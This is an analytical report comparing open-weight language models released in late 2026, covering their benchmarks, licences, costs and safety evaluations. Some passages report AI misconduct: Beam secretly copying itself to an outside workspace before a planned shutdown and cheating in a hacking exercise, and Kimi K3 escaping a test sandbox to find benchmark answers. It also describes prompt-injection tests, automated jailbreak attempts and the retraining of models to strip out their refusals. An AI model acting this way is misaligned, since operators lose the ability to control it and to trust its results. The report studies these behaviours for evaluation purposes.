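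Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, including 1.6 billion for processing images, and a context window of one million tokens. Unlike Beam, it can read images as well as text. Mistral's announcement gives 49 billion active parameters, while 褚 and Le Recul both gave 52 billion the same week. The figures probably differ in what they include, since both were in circulation well before Mistral published the weights. By either figure, Mistral Large 4 does more than twice as much computation per token as Beam.

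Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers. The training took about two months and used around 10 megawatts of power, according to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is roughly 5.6 million chip-hours, about half of what Reflection used for Beam's two main training stages. Even if all 3,800 chips had trained through the three weeks between the preview and the release, the total would have been only about 7.5 million. Mistral's model outperformed Beam on most of the published tests, even though Reflection had more hardware.

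### How good was it?

Mistral claimed on 6 October that the preview already competed with the best open models in the world and significantly outperformed any from the United States or Europe. Benchmark scores readily support the comparison with US and European models. On DeepSWE, the software-engineering test that Reflection also used, the preview scored 61.7% and Beam 44%. Lambert gives the preview 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with Beam's 30 on the same version of the index.

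The first half depended on which Chinese models Mistral chose. The DeepSWE chart that Stanciuc reproduces has Mistral Large 4 in first place, just ahead of GLM-5.3 at 61%. However, it leaves out Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 68.0 and 74.2 in Reflection's table. The two companies' figures agree for Beam, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8-Max, so the missing scores are probably comparable, and Mistral's preview would have come third at best. (The agreement also suggests that Reflection's DeepSWE figures were correct, and that any copying mistake in its table was in the SWE Atlas row.)

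Mistral released a better version on 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning guided by customers' feedback. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to the command-line test in Reflection's comparison, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral now called it the best open-weight model for coding.

Mistral's own figures put it closer to a tie for first place:

| Coding test | Mistral Large 4 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
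|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | 40% | 31% | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | 17.8% | 19.3% | 17.3% |

A lead of one point on the first test and less than half a point on the second is too small to mean much. The DeepSeek figure on Terminal-Bench is also doubtful. Mistral's chart gives 31% for the version of V4.1 Flash that DeepSeek released on 17 October, but according to Bhyllabus l'énigme, DeepSeek reported 42.3% for that version and 31.2% for the previous one. Either the testers used different setups, or Mistral compared its new model with DeepSeek's old one. If DeepSeek's figure is right, Mistral did not lead on that test. Beam scored about 3% on both tests, far behind every model in the table.

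The overall coding score is also hard to interpret. Mistral reported that the preview scored 49.8% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which is exactly the average of its scores on DeepSWE (61.7), Terminal-Bench (28.3) and SWE Atlas (59.4). If the other two scores had stayed the same, the improvement on Terminal-Bench would have raised the average to 54%, but the released model scored 48%, level with GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis tested the preview privately before launching the public version of its testing setup, so the setup or the formula may have changed. If neither did, the extra training made the model worse at something.

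Mistral has better evidence on efficiency. Its model matched GLM-5.3 on that index while using 47% fewer tokens per task, based on results that Artificial Analysis publishes. In blind comparisons of code by the data company Surge AI, graders preferred the model's answers to those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 64% of the time, to those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56% of the time, and to those of Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model, only 22% of the time.

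Mistral also promoted Large 4 for cybersecurity, claiming to have the strongest open model for cyber defense as well as coding (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But Mistral's own chart shows Large 4 scoring 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%. The index tests how well models find, reproduce and fix security flaws.

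The preview did better on one part of that index, which tests whether a model can reproduce a real flaw and then repair it. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, open or closed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the ranking partly reflects willingness to do the task rather than skill. That distinction may not matter to a defender, because a tool that refuses is useless to them, as Hugging Face had found in July.

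Mistral says the released model still refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, slightly more than Kimi K3, though an attacker with the weights can train the refusals away.

### Licence, price and customers

Mistral had often released earlier models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the software. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'*, reports that the company planned its own licence for Mistral Large 4 and gave no API price at the preview. Neither the licence nor the price was public by 23 October. Ten Houten (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, presents affordability as one of the model's main attractions, but its low token use alone doesn't show that it is affordable, because a customer's bill also depends on the price per token.

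The licence matters most to hosts. Terms like Moonshot's for Kimi K3 would help Mistral pay for training, but would leave customers with fewer suppliers than Apache 2.0 would.

Running the model privately takes less hardware than its size suggests. Mistral also offers a quantised version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips, a setup that a hospital or a mid-sized manufacturer could afford. At half a byte each, 1.05 trillion parameters take up about 525 gigabytes, which would fit in the roughly 750 gigabytes of memory on four B200s.

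The intended customers are governments and large organizations in industries such as finance, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals and shipping. Some already use the model for automated penetration testing, in which agents probe a company's own software for ways to break in. Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, reported that the model found security flaws in source code about as reliably as other leading models. The company also liked being able to customize the model and run it where clients require their data to stay.

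### The European case

Mensch argues that European companies can't let their most important AI depend on a foreign supplier's choice to continue the service. The risk of losing access had become real in June 2026, when Washington's export-control directive took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. According to 褚, Mensch also rejects replacing American models with another country's. By the end of October, Mistral was selling its model to businesses that feared losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

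In the United States, the argument is mainly about China and the two big closed labs. Capelouto and Gold presented Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. Axios reported that American startups and investors also want an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI so that they don't depend on one or two suppliers. American companies have much less reason than French ones to worry that the US government will cut off their access to American models.

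The European argument supports open weights more strongly than it supports European ones. A French bank that downloads Beam can keep running it whatever Washington decides, and the same is true of Kimi K3. A European developer adds a supplier for the next version and a service for the many customers who don't want to run a model themselves. Mistral offers that service through a European deployment that it operates end to end, under European law and without relying on other digital service providers. It also trained the model on more than 160 languages, including every official EU language, which an American developer might not bother to do.

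Mistral's independence does not extend to its hardware. Its data centers run on Nvidia chips, and the US government already uses export controls to decide who may buy the most advanced ones. A new restriction could prevent the large expansion that Mensch is planning, though the chips Mistral already has would keep working.

### Was it a coordinated push?

The release of two models in two days, both aimed at the same Chinese rivals and both initially without weights, looks like a joint campaign. Some of the companies had worked together on policy. Reflection, Mistral, Meta and Nvidia all signed the July letter supporting open weights. In June, The Information reported that Reflection and other American developers were pressing the Trump administration for looser rules on open models, arguing that such models were less advanced than closed ones.

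Nvidia is the most plausible organizer of these releases. It had invested about $800 million in Reflection and encouraged the company's move into open models. It had also agreed to build frontier open models with Mistral, according to the newsletter *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano*. Both companies trained on Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia benefits from these releases whenever they happen, so its interest doesn't explain why they came in the same week.

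The shared rivals are also weak evidence, because GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen were the best open-weight models available, and any developer releasing a new model would have had to compare it with them.

The companies' own schedules explain the dates better. Reflection had planned to release Beam in early 2026, which would have been months before Mistral Large 4. In July, it started paying SpaceX for Nvidia's GB300 chips. If it trained Beam on those chips, about eight weeks for the two main training stages and some time for testing would put the release in roughly early October. Reflection also had investors to satisfy and $150 million a month to pay. Mistral had reason to hurry too, because it had fallen out of the top 20 just after raising money to catch up. Both companies may have been able to train at this scale in the summer of 2026 partly because they got access to Nvidia's newest chips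 at about the same time.

The companies also behaved like competitors, which suggests that they were not running a joint campaign. Mistral's announcement came one day after Beam's, and its DeepSWE chart already showed Beam in last place. Meta then published the weights of a stronger model than Beam while both startups were still preparing to release theirs. Lambert calls this "cut-throat".

Lambert also observes that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. A Western developer can therefore win customers by being ahead of the other Western developers, even if its model is not the best open model in the world. That gave Reflection, Mistral and Meta a reason to race one another and to announce their models before the weights were ready.

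## Beam's published weights, licence, safety testing and cost per task

Reflection posted Beam's weights on Hugging Face on 16 October, 11 days after announcing the model and a day after Meta released a larger one, Muse Spark Open. The release let anyone with the hardware run Beam privately, under a licence with very few conditions.

### What Reflection published

Beam's weights come in three number formats. BF16 stores each parameter in two bytes, so the model's 501.3 billion parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes. FP8 uses one byte per parameter, which halves the size. NVFP4, a four-bit format for Nvidia's newest chips, needs roughly 280 gigabytes, including the scaling factors stored with the numbers. In NVFP4, Beam would fit in the memory of two Nvidia B200s, half as many as Mistral's compressed model uses. The smaller formats lose some quality, according to Deutscher's *Reflection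 AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (2026).

The release also included the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), a reference implementation, and ready-made settings for several popular serving engines, the programs that run a model for many users at once. Mirror, Reflection's command-line harness, gives Beam its tools and passes back the results. Developers who want to change the model get post-training recipes, or code templates for training it further, and tools for measuring how that training affects its abilities and safeguards.

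A small companion model called a drafter, with 1.93 billion parameters, makes Beam faster by predicting the next few tokens. Beam then checks the predictions together and keeps those before the first one it rejects. Checking several tokens in one pass takes much less time than writing them one by one, because the chips don't have to fetch the parameters from memory again for each token.

Beam also needs less memory for long documents than a conventional design would. A model stores a record of earlier tokens for each attention layer that might use them. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam has five local layers for every global one, and a local layer uses only the last 512 tokens. Given the other dimensions in the report, the record for a full million-token context takes about 35 gigabytes at two bytes per number. If all 52 layers were global, it would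 take about 210 gigabytes.

### What stayed private

Reflection did not release its complete pre-training data or its training pipeline, as Turing Post notes, but the technical report describes the data. English web pages and code each supplied about 35% of the training tokens, science and mathematics 24%, and web pages in other languages 5%. Only 13.7 trillion of the 23.8 trillion tokens were distinct, because Reflection repeated the material it valued most. The average piece of code appeared 2.3 times in the training data.

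Even with this, Beam is open-weight rather than open-source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The report gives the proportions of Beam's training data and many of the filtering methods. But some of the web pages came from unnamed third-party suppliers, and the program that extracted text from those pages is proprietary.

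Not having the training data makes little difference to most companies, since they can run and modify Beam without it. It matters to a publisher that wants to know whether Beam was trained on its books, or to a researcher who suspects that the training text included test questions. Reflection says it removed text that overlapped with its tests, but outsiders can't check this.

### Muse Spark Open and the two licences

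Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion per token, and a context window of one million tokens. Unlike Beam, it can read images. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treated the release as a change of direction for Meta, which had been keeping its best models closed. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, but Marshall points out that, by the two companies' own scores, neither it nor Beam matches the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

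Meta also advertises the model as one that people can run at home. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold all of it. The model fits if each parameter takes one byte, but not if it takes two. Each machine reads 1.2 terabytes from memory per second, and generating a token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of parameters. If the machines take turns, the pair can therefore write at most about 29 tokens per second, which is enough for one developer who can tolerate some waiting. A four-bit version of Beam, converted for Apple's chips, should fit on one of these machines.

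Beam is released under the Apache 2.0 licence. A company that passes the model on must include the licence text, keep the copyright notices and mark any files it changed. Meta wrote its own Muse Model License, which it describes as having "limited commercial terms". Products built on Meta's model must display the words "Built with Muse Spark Open", and a business with revenue above $20 million must also sign a separate agreement with Meta before selling others access to the model.

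A startup might train one of these models further on legal documents and sell a tool that reviews contracts. With Beam, it could call the result whatever it likes, keep its modified weights secret or sell them, and owe Reflection nothing however large it grows. With Muse Spark Open, it would have to show Meta's label. That would matter little unless it supplied the tool to law firms that put their own names on it, because their clients would then learn whose model the tool uses.

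The revenue condition becomes a problem if the startup succeeds. A cloud company that hosts the model and charges by the token is plainly selling access to it, while a company that sends customers finished contract reviews probably isn't. If customers can type their own questions into the tool, the case is less clear, and the startup would need a lawyer to read the licence. It might then have to negotiate with Meta just when it has the most to lose by changing models. The condition closely resembles the one in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, so an American host can't avoid such terms by switching to Meta's model. A bank that uses the model only for its own staff has little to worry about from either American licence.

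### Training a model to refuse

When Reflection announced Beam on 5 October, final red-teaming was still under way, according to Constantin. The data company Handshake supplied 1,000 hours of red-teaming in total, and Mercor, another data company, supplied 500. Reflection's own staff added more than 2,000 attempted attacks over 96 hours. Much of the outside work took place earlier, during development, and Reflection used the failures to train the next version. Reflection has not said how many of the hours fell in the 11 days before release.

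Beam's refusals come mostly from a second model, which Reflection trained for safety and later merged into Beam. In the first stage of safety training, a model read Reflection's safety policy and a request, then wrote several answers, including its reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. Another model then rewrote the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy. The safety model trained on these examples without seeing the policy, so it had to learn the policy's principles rather than look them up.

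Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but it made the model too cautious. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its answer rate on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the safety model with the main one then lowered the refusal rate by 4.4% and raised the answer rate by 9.9%. After both steps, Beam's refusal rate was about 3.5% higher than after the first stage, and its answer rate was about 1.6% lower.

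### Results on misuse tests

Reflection's own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, uses conversations written by people to cover 15 kinds of harm, from fraud to biological weapons. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of the harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models tested. It answered 81.5% of the harmless requests, all of which touch on sensitive subjects, but failed to answer about one in eight of the plainly innocent ones. On 100,000 real user prompts, it refused or redirected 3.4%, about the same as Kimi K3.

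The table shows some of the results for Beam and four rivals. Higher is better in the first two rows and lower is better in the last two.

| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Inkling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused or redirected harmful requests about biological weapons | 83.3% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| Refused or redirected harmful hacking requests | 88.9% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
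| Carried out harmful tasks as an agent | 14.5% | 7.0% | 9.8% | 4.4% | 37.0% |
| Obeyed instructions planted in a document or message | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 43.4% |

Beam had an advantage in the first three rows because Reflection designed the suite and used it to guide the safety training. A test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, is a better check. Beam refused 64.6% of the test's high-risk biology requests, second among 13 models to Meta's small Muse Glimmer, while ten of the others refused less than 36%. So Beam refuses more than most open models, but it still let through more than a third of the requests it should have refused.

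The third row is the most worrying for a model built for agentic work. In these tests, an automated adversary gives the model a legitimate task, then steers it toward a harmful one over as many as 15 turns. Beam complied twice as often as Kimi K3 and three times as often as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Reflection included Beam's lead in chat in its report summary, but that lead doesn't extend to the agentic work Reflection is selling the model for.

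The last row shows how often prompt injection succeeded. CAISI had found Chinese models more susceptible to it than American ones, but in this test three newer Chinese models almost never followed the injected instructions, while the American model Inkling did so more than 40% of the time. A short rule in Mirror's instructions, telling the model to treat everything its tools return as data, reduced Beam's rate to 0.3%. However, the test used only one wording of the injection, and a real attacker would try others.

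### Dangerous abilities

Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. The rating means Beam does not materially add to the danger from comparable open-weight models already available.

For biology, the company ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific background. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, with no other help, to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous historical virus. They had five hours, and an expert scored the plans. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total.

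Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish that because it had no group working without a model. The high score is hard to dismiss as an outlier, since the danger comes from the rare novice who succeeds. The trial gives weak evidence that Beam is no worse than Kimi K3, the comparison the rating depends on.

Loss of control covers behavior such as resisting shutdown or evading oversight. Reflection had another model stage 16 situations in which Beam could break a rule against such behavior while doing an ordinary job. Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled monitoring. But in one scenario, Beam learned that its operators would shut it down before it could finish, and it began copying itself to an outside workspace without disclosing this. It had usually acknowledged in its reasoning that such copying was not allowed. Beam's violation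 rate across the three scenarios about unauthorized persistence was 0.3, and all the violations came from that scenario. If the three had similar numbers of runs, Beam began copying itself in about nine out of ten runs of that scenario.

Beam's reasoning suggested that it acted to complete the job rather than to survive. Reflection adds that several other models scored zero only because they failed to detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Both points are fair, but a company that leaves Beam running on its servers should still restrict where the model can send files.

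### Outside evaluations

Two security companies tested Beam before release. Reflection commissioned the work and published the results, so they are less independent than a government test.

Irregular tested Beam on private hacking challenges. The model succeeded on 43% to 60% of the individual tasks, depending on the category, but did not complete any of the long scenarios that require carrying out an attack from start to finish. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the threat.

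Gray Swan used an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal. Single attempts rarely worked. The attacker eventually succeeded in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but in most of those in other areas, including hacking and general harmful content. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 87% (1 − 0.99^200).

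Gray Swan also tested whether Beam would cheat in a hacking exercise when cheating was the easy way to finish. Beam followed the rules in all five runs where it could win without cheating, but broke them in four of the five where it could not.

Meta released less detail with its announcement. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and it says the model met the release thresholds in its internal framework. It planned to publish a full evaluation report later.

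### Removing the safeguards

Almost all these refusal rates describe Beam as Reflection released it. A model learns to refuse late in training, after it has acquired its knowledge. Anyone who downloads Beam can weaken its refusals while leaving the knowledge largely intact, by training it further on examples of obedient answers. The retraining takes far less computing than the original training, so the House committees' estimate of a few thousand dollars is plausible. Reflection tested compressed versions of Beam and versions with hostile instructions, and found that compression made little difference. But its report gives no safety results for a copy retrained to comply, which is what a serious attacker would use.

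Beam scored 61% on a SecureBio test that asks about practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. This was the highest score of 13 models, although the top five were within a point of one another. The median expert biologist scored below 31% on questions in their own field. Answering questions is much easier than doing the laboratory work, but only refusals prevent users from getting this knowledge from Beam.

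Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because it is harder to give a model knowledge it never had. Reflection excluded practical hacking material such as malware code. For future models, it plans filters that target other specific harms.

Reflection also can't recall copies of Beam that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but the people it most wants to install it are the least likely to do so.

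The company responds, in part, that Beam adds little to an existing danger, because an attacker who wants an open model can download Kimi K3, which is more capable and refuses less. This argument is persuasive for Beam, but it has a weakness as a general rule. Each developer can compare its model with the strongest one already available, so the total danger can keep rising without any single release appearing responsible.

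Reflection also argues that openness makes models safer, because outsiders can inspect them and find vulnerabilities. Researchers can now rerun the self-copying scenario on Beam itself, trace what happens inside the model and test a remedy without asking permission. Defenders can also run the model on material that a closed service might refuse to handle, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 in July. The argument is strongest for software, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it before an attacker exploits it. It is much weaker for biology, where defenders can know about a vulnerability and still have no vaccine.

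### Cost per task

In Marshall's survey of companies buying AI infrastructure, 23% named the price per million tokens as a factor in September, up from 11% in August. What they actually pay for a task is

cost = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price

Marshall gives an example in which each model charges a single price for all its tokens. Model A charges $1 per million tokens and uses 30,000 to fix a bug, so the fix costs 3 cents. Model B charges $2 per million but uses only 10,000, so the fix costs 2 cents. B's tokens are twice as expensive, but A needs three times as many. If B charged $3, the two fixes would cost the same. In general, the model with the higher token price is cheaper per task when the ratio of prices is smaller than the ratio of token counts.

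Shorter answers save less in agentic work, because a coding agent reads far more than it writes. Four hosts listed Muse Spark Open on its first day at $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. At those prices, a task in which an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 40,000 costs 79.5 cents, of which 62.5 cents is for reading. Halving the writing to 20,000 tokens lowers the total to 71 cents, a saving of about 11%. The saving is often somewhat larger, because an agent rereads its own earlier output at each step, so writing less also reduces what it reads.

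Beam had no price to put into the formula because Reflection was still deciding what to charge. Reflection's own service was free during a public beta, with daily limits, and hosts such as Baseten set their own prices. Marshall observed that Reflection had published token counts without a price, whereas Meta had done the reverse.

Cost data for Chinese models is also incomplete. Beam AI, a software company unrelated to the Beam model, lists Moonshot's prices as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. It does not name the model, but it mentions the pause in subscriptions that followed Kimi K3's launch, so the prices are almost certainly K3's. Rereading cached tokens, which the service has recently processed and stored, costs $0.30 per million. Reflection's chart of token use omits Kimi K3, so there is no count of the tokens K3 and Beam use on the same tasks.

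It is still possible to work out what Beam would have to cost. If Kimi K3 also reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000, the task costs $1.80 without caching, of which $1.50 is for reading and $0.30 for writing. If 90% of the reading comes from the cache, which is realistic for an agent that often rereads the same files, the cost falls to about $0.59.

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate gives the cost per solved task, which accounts for failed attempts. K3 solves 68.0% of DeepSWE tasks and Beam solves 44.4%. At those rates, K3 with caching would cost about 86 cents per solved task, and Beam would have to cost less than 38 cents per attempt to beat it. If Beam used the same number of tokens at Muse Spark Open's prices, with no caching discount, it would cost $1.60 per solved task. That is nearly twice as much as K3 with caching but well below the $2.65 that K3 would cost without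 it. A host's discount for cached tokens could therefore matter more than how concise Beam is.

These figures also exclude the cost of the time a programmer spends finding failed attempts. Until Beam has a settled price and someone publishes comparable token counts, a company can compare costs more accurately by running a few dozen of its own tasks through both models and dividing each bill by the number of results it would accept.

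## The gap with Chinese models by December 2026

DeepSeek updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October, the day after Reflection posted Beam's weights. Six days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger version of the model that Reflection had already conceded was ahead. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which became the best American open-weight model.

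### Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Kimi's blog, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields, rather than by pre-training a new model. K3.1 Pro came out 14 weeks after K3 and is a good example of how much a developer can gain by continuing post-training. Reflection had said that Beam's scores were still rising when its reinforcement learning ended.

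The largest gain was in command-line work. Moonshot reported that its new model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mistral's chart had put the original K3 at 21%. In outside tests of the new model, Artificial Analysis measured 67%, the highest score of any model it tested, open or closed, and Amazon measured 63.3%.

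Other gains were smaller. The score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding projects rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. K3.1 Pro also remained far behind in science. It scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, the set of research tasks that Artificial Analysis added to its index in October, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. On the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

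Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for K3.1 Pro, a third less than K3's apparent prices. But according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model generated 150 million tokens on the previous version of the index, compared with a median of 87 million, and cost $2.11 per task. On the new version, OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 per task and scored nine points higher than K3.1 Pro. The two versions contain different tasks, so the costs aren't strictly comparable, but a customer can no longer assume that the best open-weight model is cheaper than a closed one.

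### Removing the hacking material

Moonshot says it left cyberattack-related material out of K3.1 Pro's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the effect on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
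| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the new ability in place. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 points, about a sixth of which was lost.

This is probably unavoidable in a good programming model. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code closely, guess what will break, write a program to test the guess and keep trying when it fails. Programmers want the same abilities for fixing bugs. Even if Moonshot removed examples of attacks from the training data, it could not remove these general abilities without ruining the product.

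By its own test, Moonshot achieved its stated aim, because the released model scores below a rival that anyone can already download, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. How long the effect lasts is less certain. K3.1 Pro starts from K3's weights, so Moonshot presumably kept the material out of only the later training, and a skilled group with enough computing power could try to add it back.

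AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fear of AI-powered attacks. Moonshot also had a more specific reason for caution, because K3 had escaped from a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### Amazon's Ergo

Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists a context window of about one million tokens. Like Beam, Ergo handles only text. Amazon wrote its own licence for the model, as Meta did for Muse Spark Open.

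Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and most of the models this report covers. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2, a leading closed model, for comparison.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Muse Spark Open | Beam | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 42.0 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 65.2 |
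| Terminal-Bench-Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 70.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 49.7 | 48.5 | 76.4 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 72.6 |

Amazon ran most of these tests itself, though the AutomationBench-AA scores come from an independent leaderboard. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats Ergo on eight of the nine public tests. Ergo leads all the other open-weight models on Amazon's three private tests, which use tasks from the company's own businesses.

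Amazon considers the private tests the most objective because it keeps their data out of training, which prevents Ergo from having memorized the answers. But a team building a model for Amazon's engineers will naturally train it on work similar to what the tests cover, so Ergo's lead on them is weaker evidence of how it would do at a bank.

Amazon also left DeepSeek and Qwen out of its comparison. Ergo ranks second on DeepSWE among the models Amazon shows, but its score of 74.2 is the same as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's in Reflection's table in early October, before DeepSeek's update. Ergo is still a real advance for American open models. It beats GLM-5.3, which had clearly outscored Beam, on 11 of Amazon's 12 tests.

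Beam is last or tied for last on every test in the table. Amazon measured it at 42.0 on DeepSWE, close to the 44.4 that Reflection reported, so an unfavorable setup does not explain the result. Size explains part of the gap, because Ergo uses more than twice as many parameters per token as Beam. But Beam had also fallen behind Inkling 2 Small, the successor to the first model from Thinking Machines Lab, another American startup. Inkling 2 Small scored 67.3 on DeepSWE and 51.3 on AI SWE, which also put it ahead of Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open.

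Mistral's released model may be better than the table shows. The 30.1 in the table for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much closer to the 28% Mistral reported for the October preview than to the 41% it reported for the released model, so Amazon may have tested the preview.

The Artificial Analysis index ranks the October models in much the same order. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that the preview of Mistral Large 4 ranked behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek on the old version of the index. Its score fell from 38 to 25 on the new version, level with Muse Spark Open, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Both models scored well above Beam, which got 17.7.

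### Ergo's price

Senior House Republicans called in November for cheaper American models, and Ergo is one by list price. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens for Ergo, $3 per million output tokens and $0.03 per million cached input tokens. Cached input for K3.1 Pro costs $0.20 per million tokens after a 90% discount.

The saving per task is much smaller. On AI SWE, Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, about 10% less than K3.1 Pro's $1.58. Each of Ergo's token prices is at most half of Moonshot's, so if Amazon used these prices in its comparison, Ergo must have used at least 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Reflection is trying to make Beam use fewer. Ergo still finished sooner, in 14.3 minutes against 21.7, probably because Amazon's service generates more than 400 tokens per second, compared with the 77 that Artificial Analysis measured for K3.1 Pro.

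The cost gap widens again when success rates are included. Ergo costs $2.16 per solved task and K3.1 Pro $2.70, based on dividing each model's cost per task by the share of tasks it solved. Ergo is therefore about 20% cheaper on the kind of work Amazon tested.

Amazon has a clearer reason than Reflection to give a model away. Laskin expects open models to create demand for the computing that runs them, and Amazon already sells that computing. Amazon also designs its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Amazon optimized Ergo for them. Reflection rented some of its training sandboxes from Amazon and now has to compete with both Amazon's model and its cloud.

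### Turning scores into days

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on how language models work, calculated how far behind the open-weight models were on 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which, unlike the main index, places models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high:

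lag = date of comparison − first date on which a closed model had reached that score

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, became available 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

Ergo scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 175 days before Ergo's release. Two days after the release, the lag was 177 days, or about six months. The leading Chinese and American open-weight models were thus 84 days apart.

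A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops suddenly. The lag on release day is a fairer basis for comparing models from different periods:

| Model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

By this measure, K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed models at its release than R1 had been in January 2025, when it alarmed investors. The lag is only 52 days if measured to 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service. That is arguably the better comparison, because the closed models' dates also mark when customers got access.

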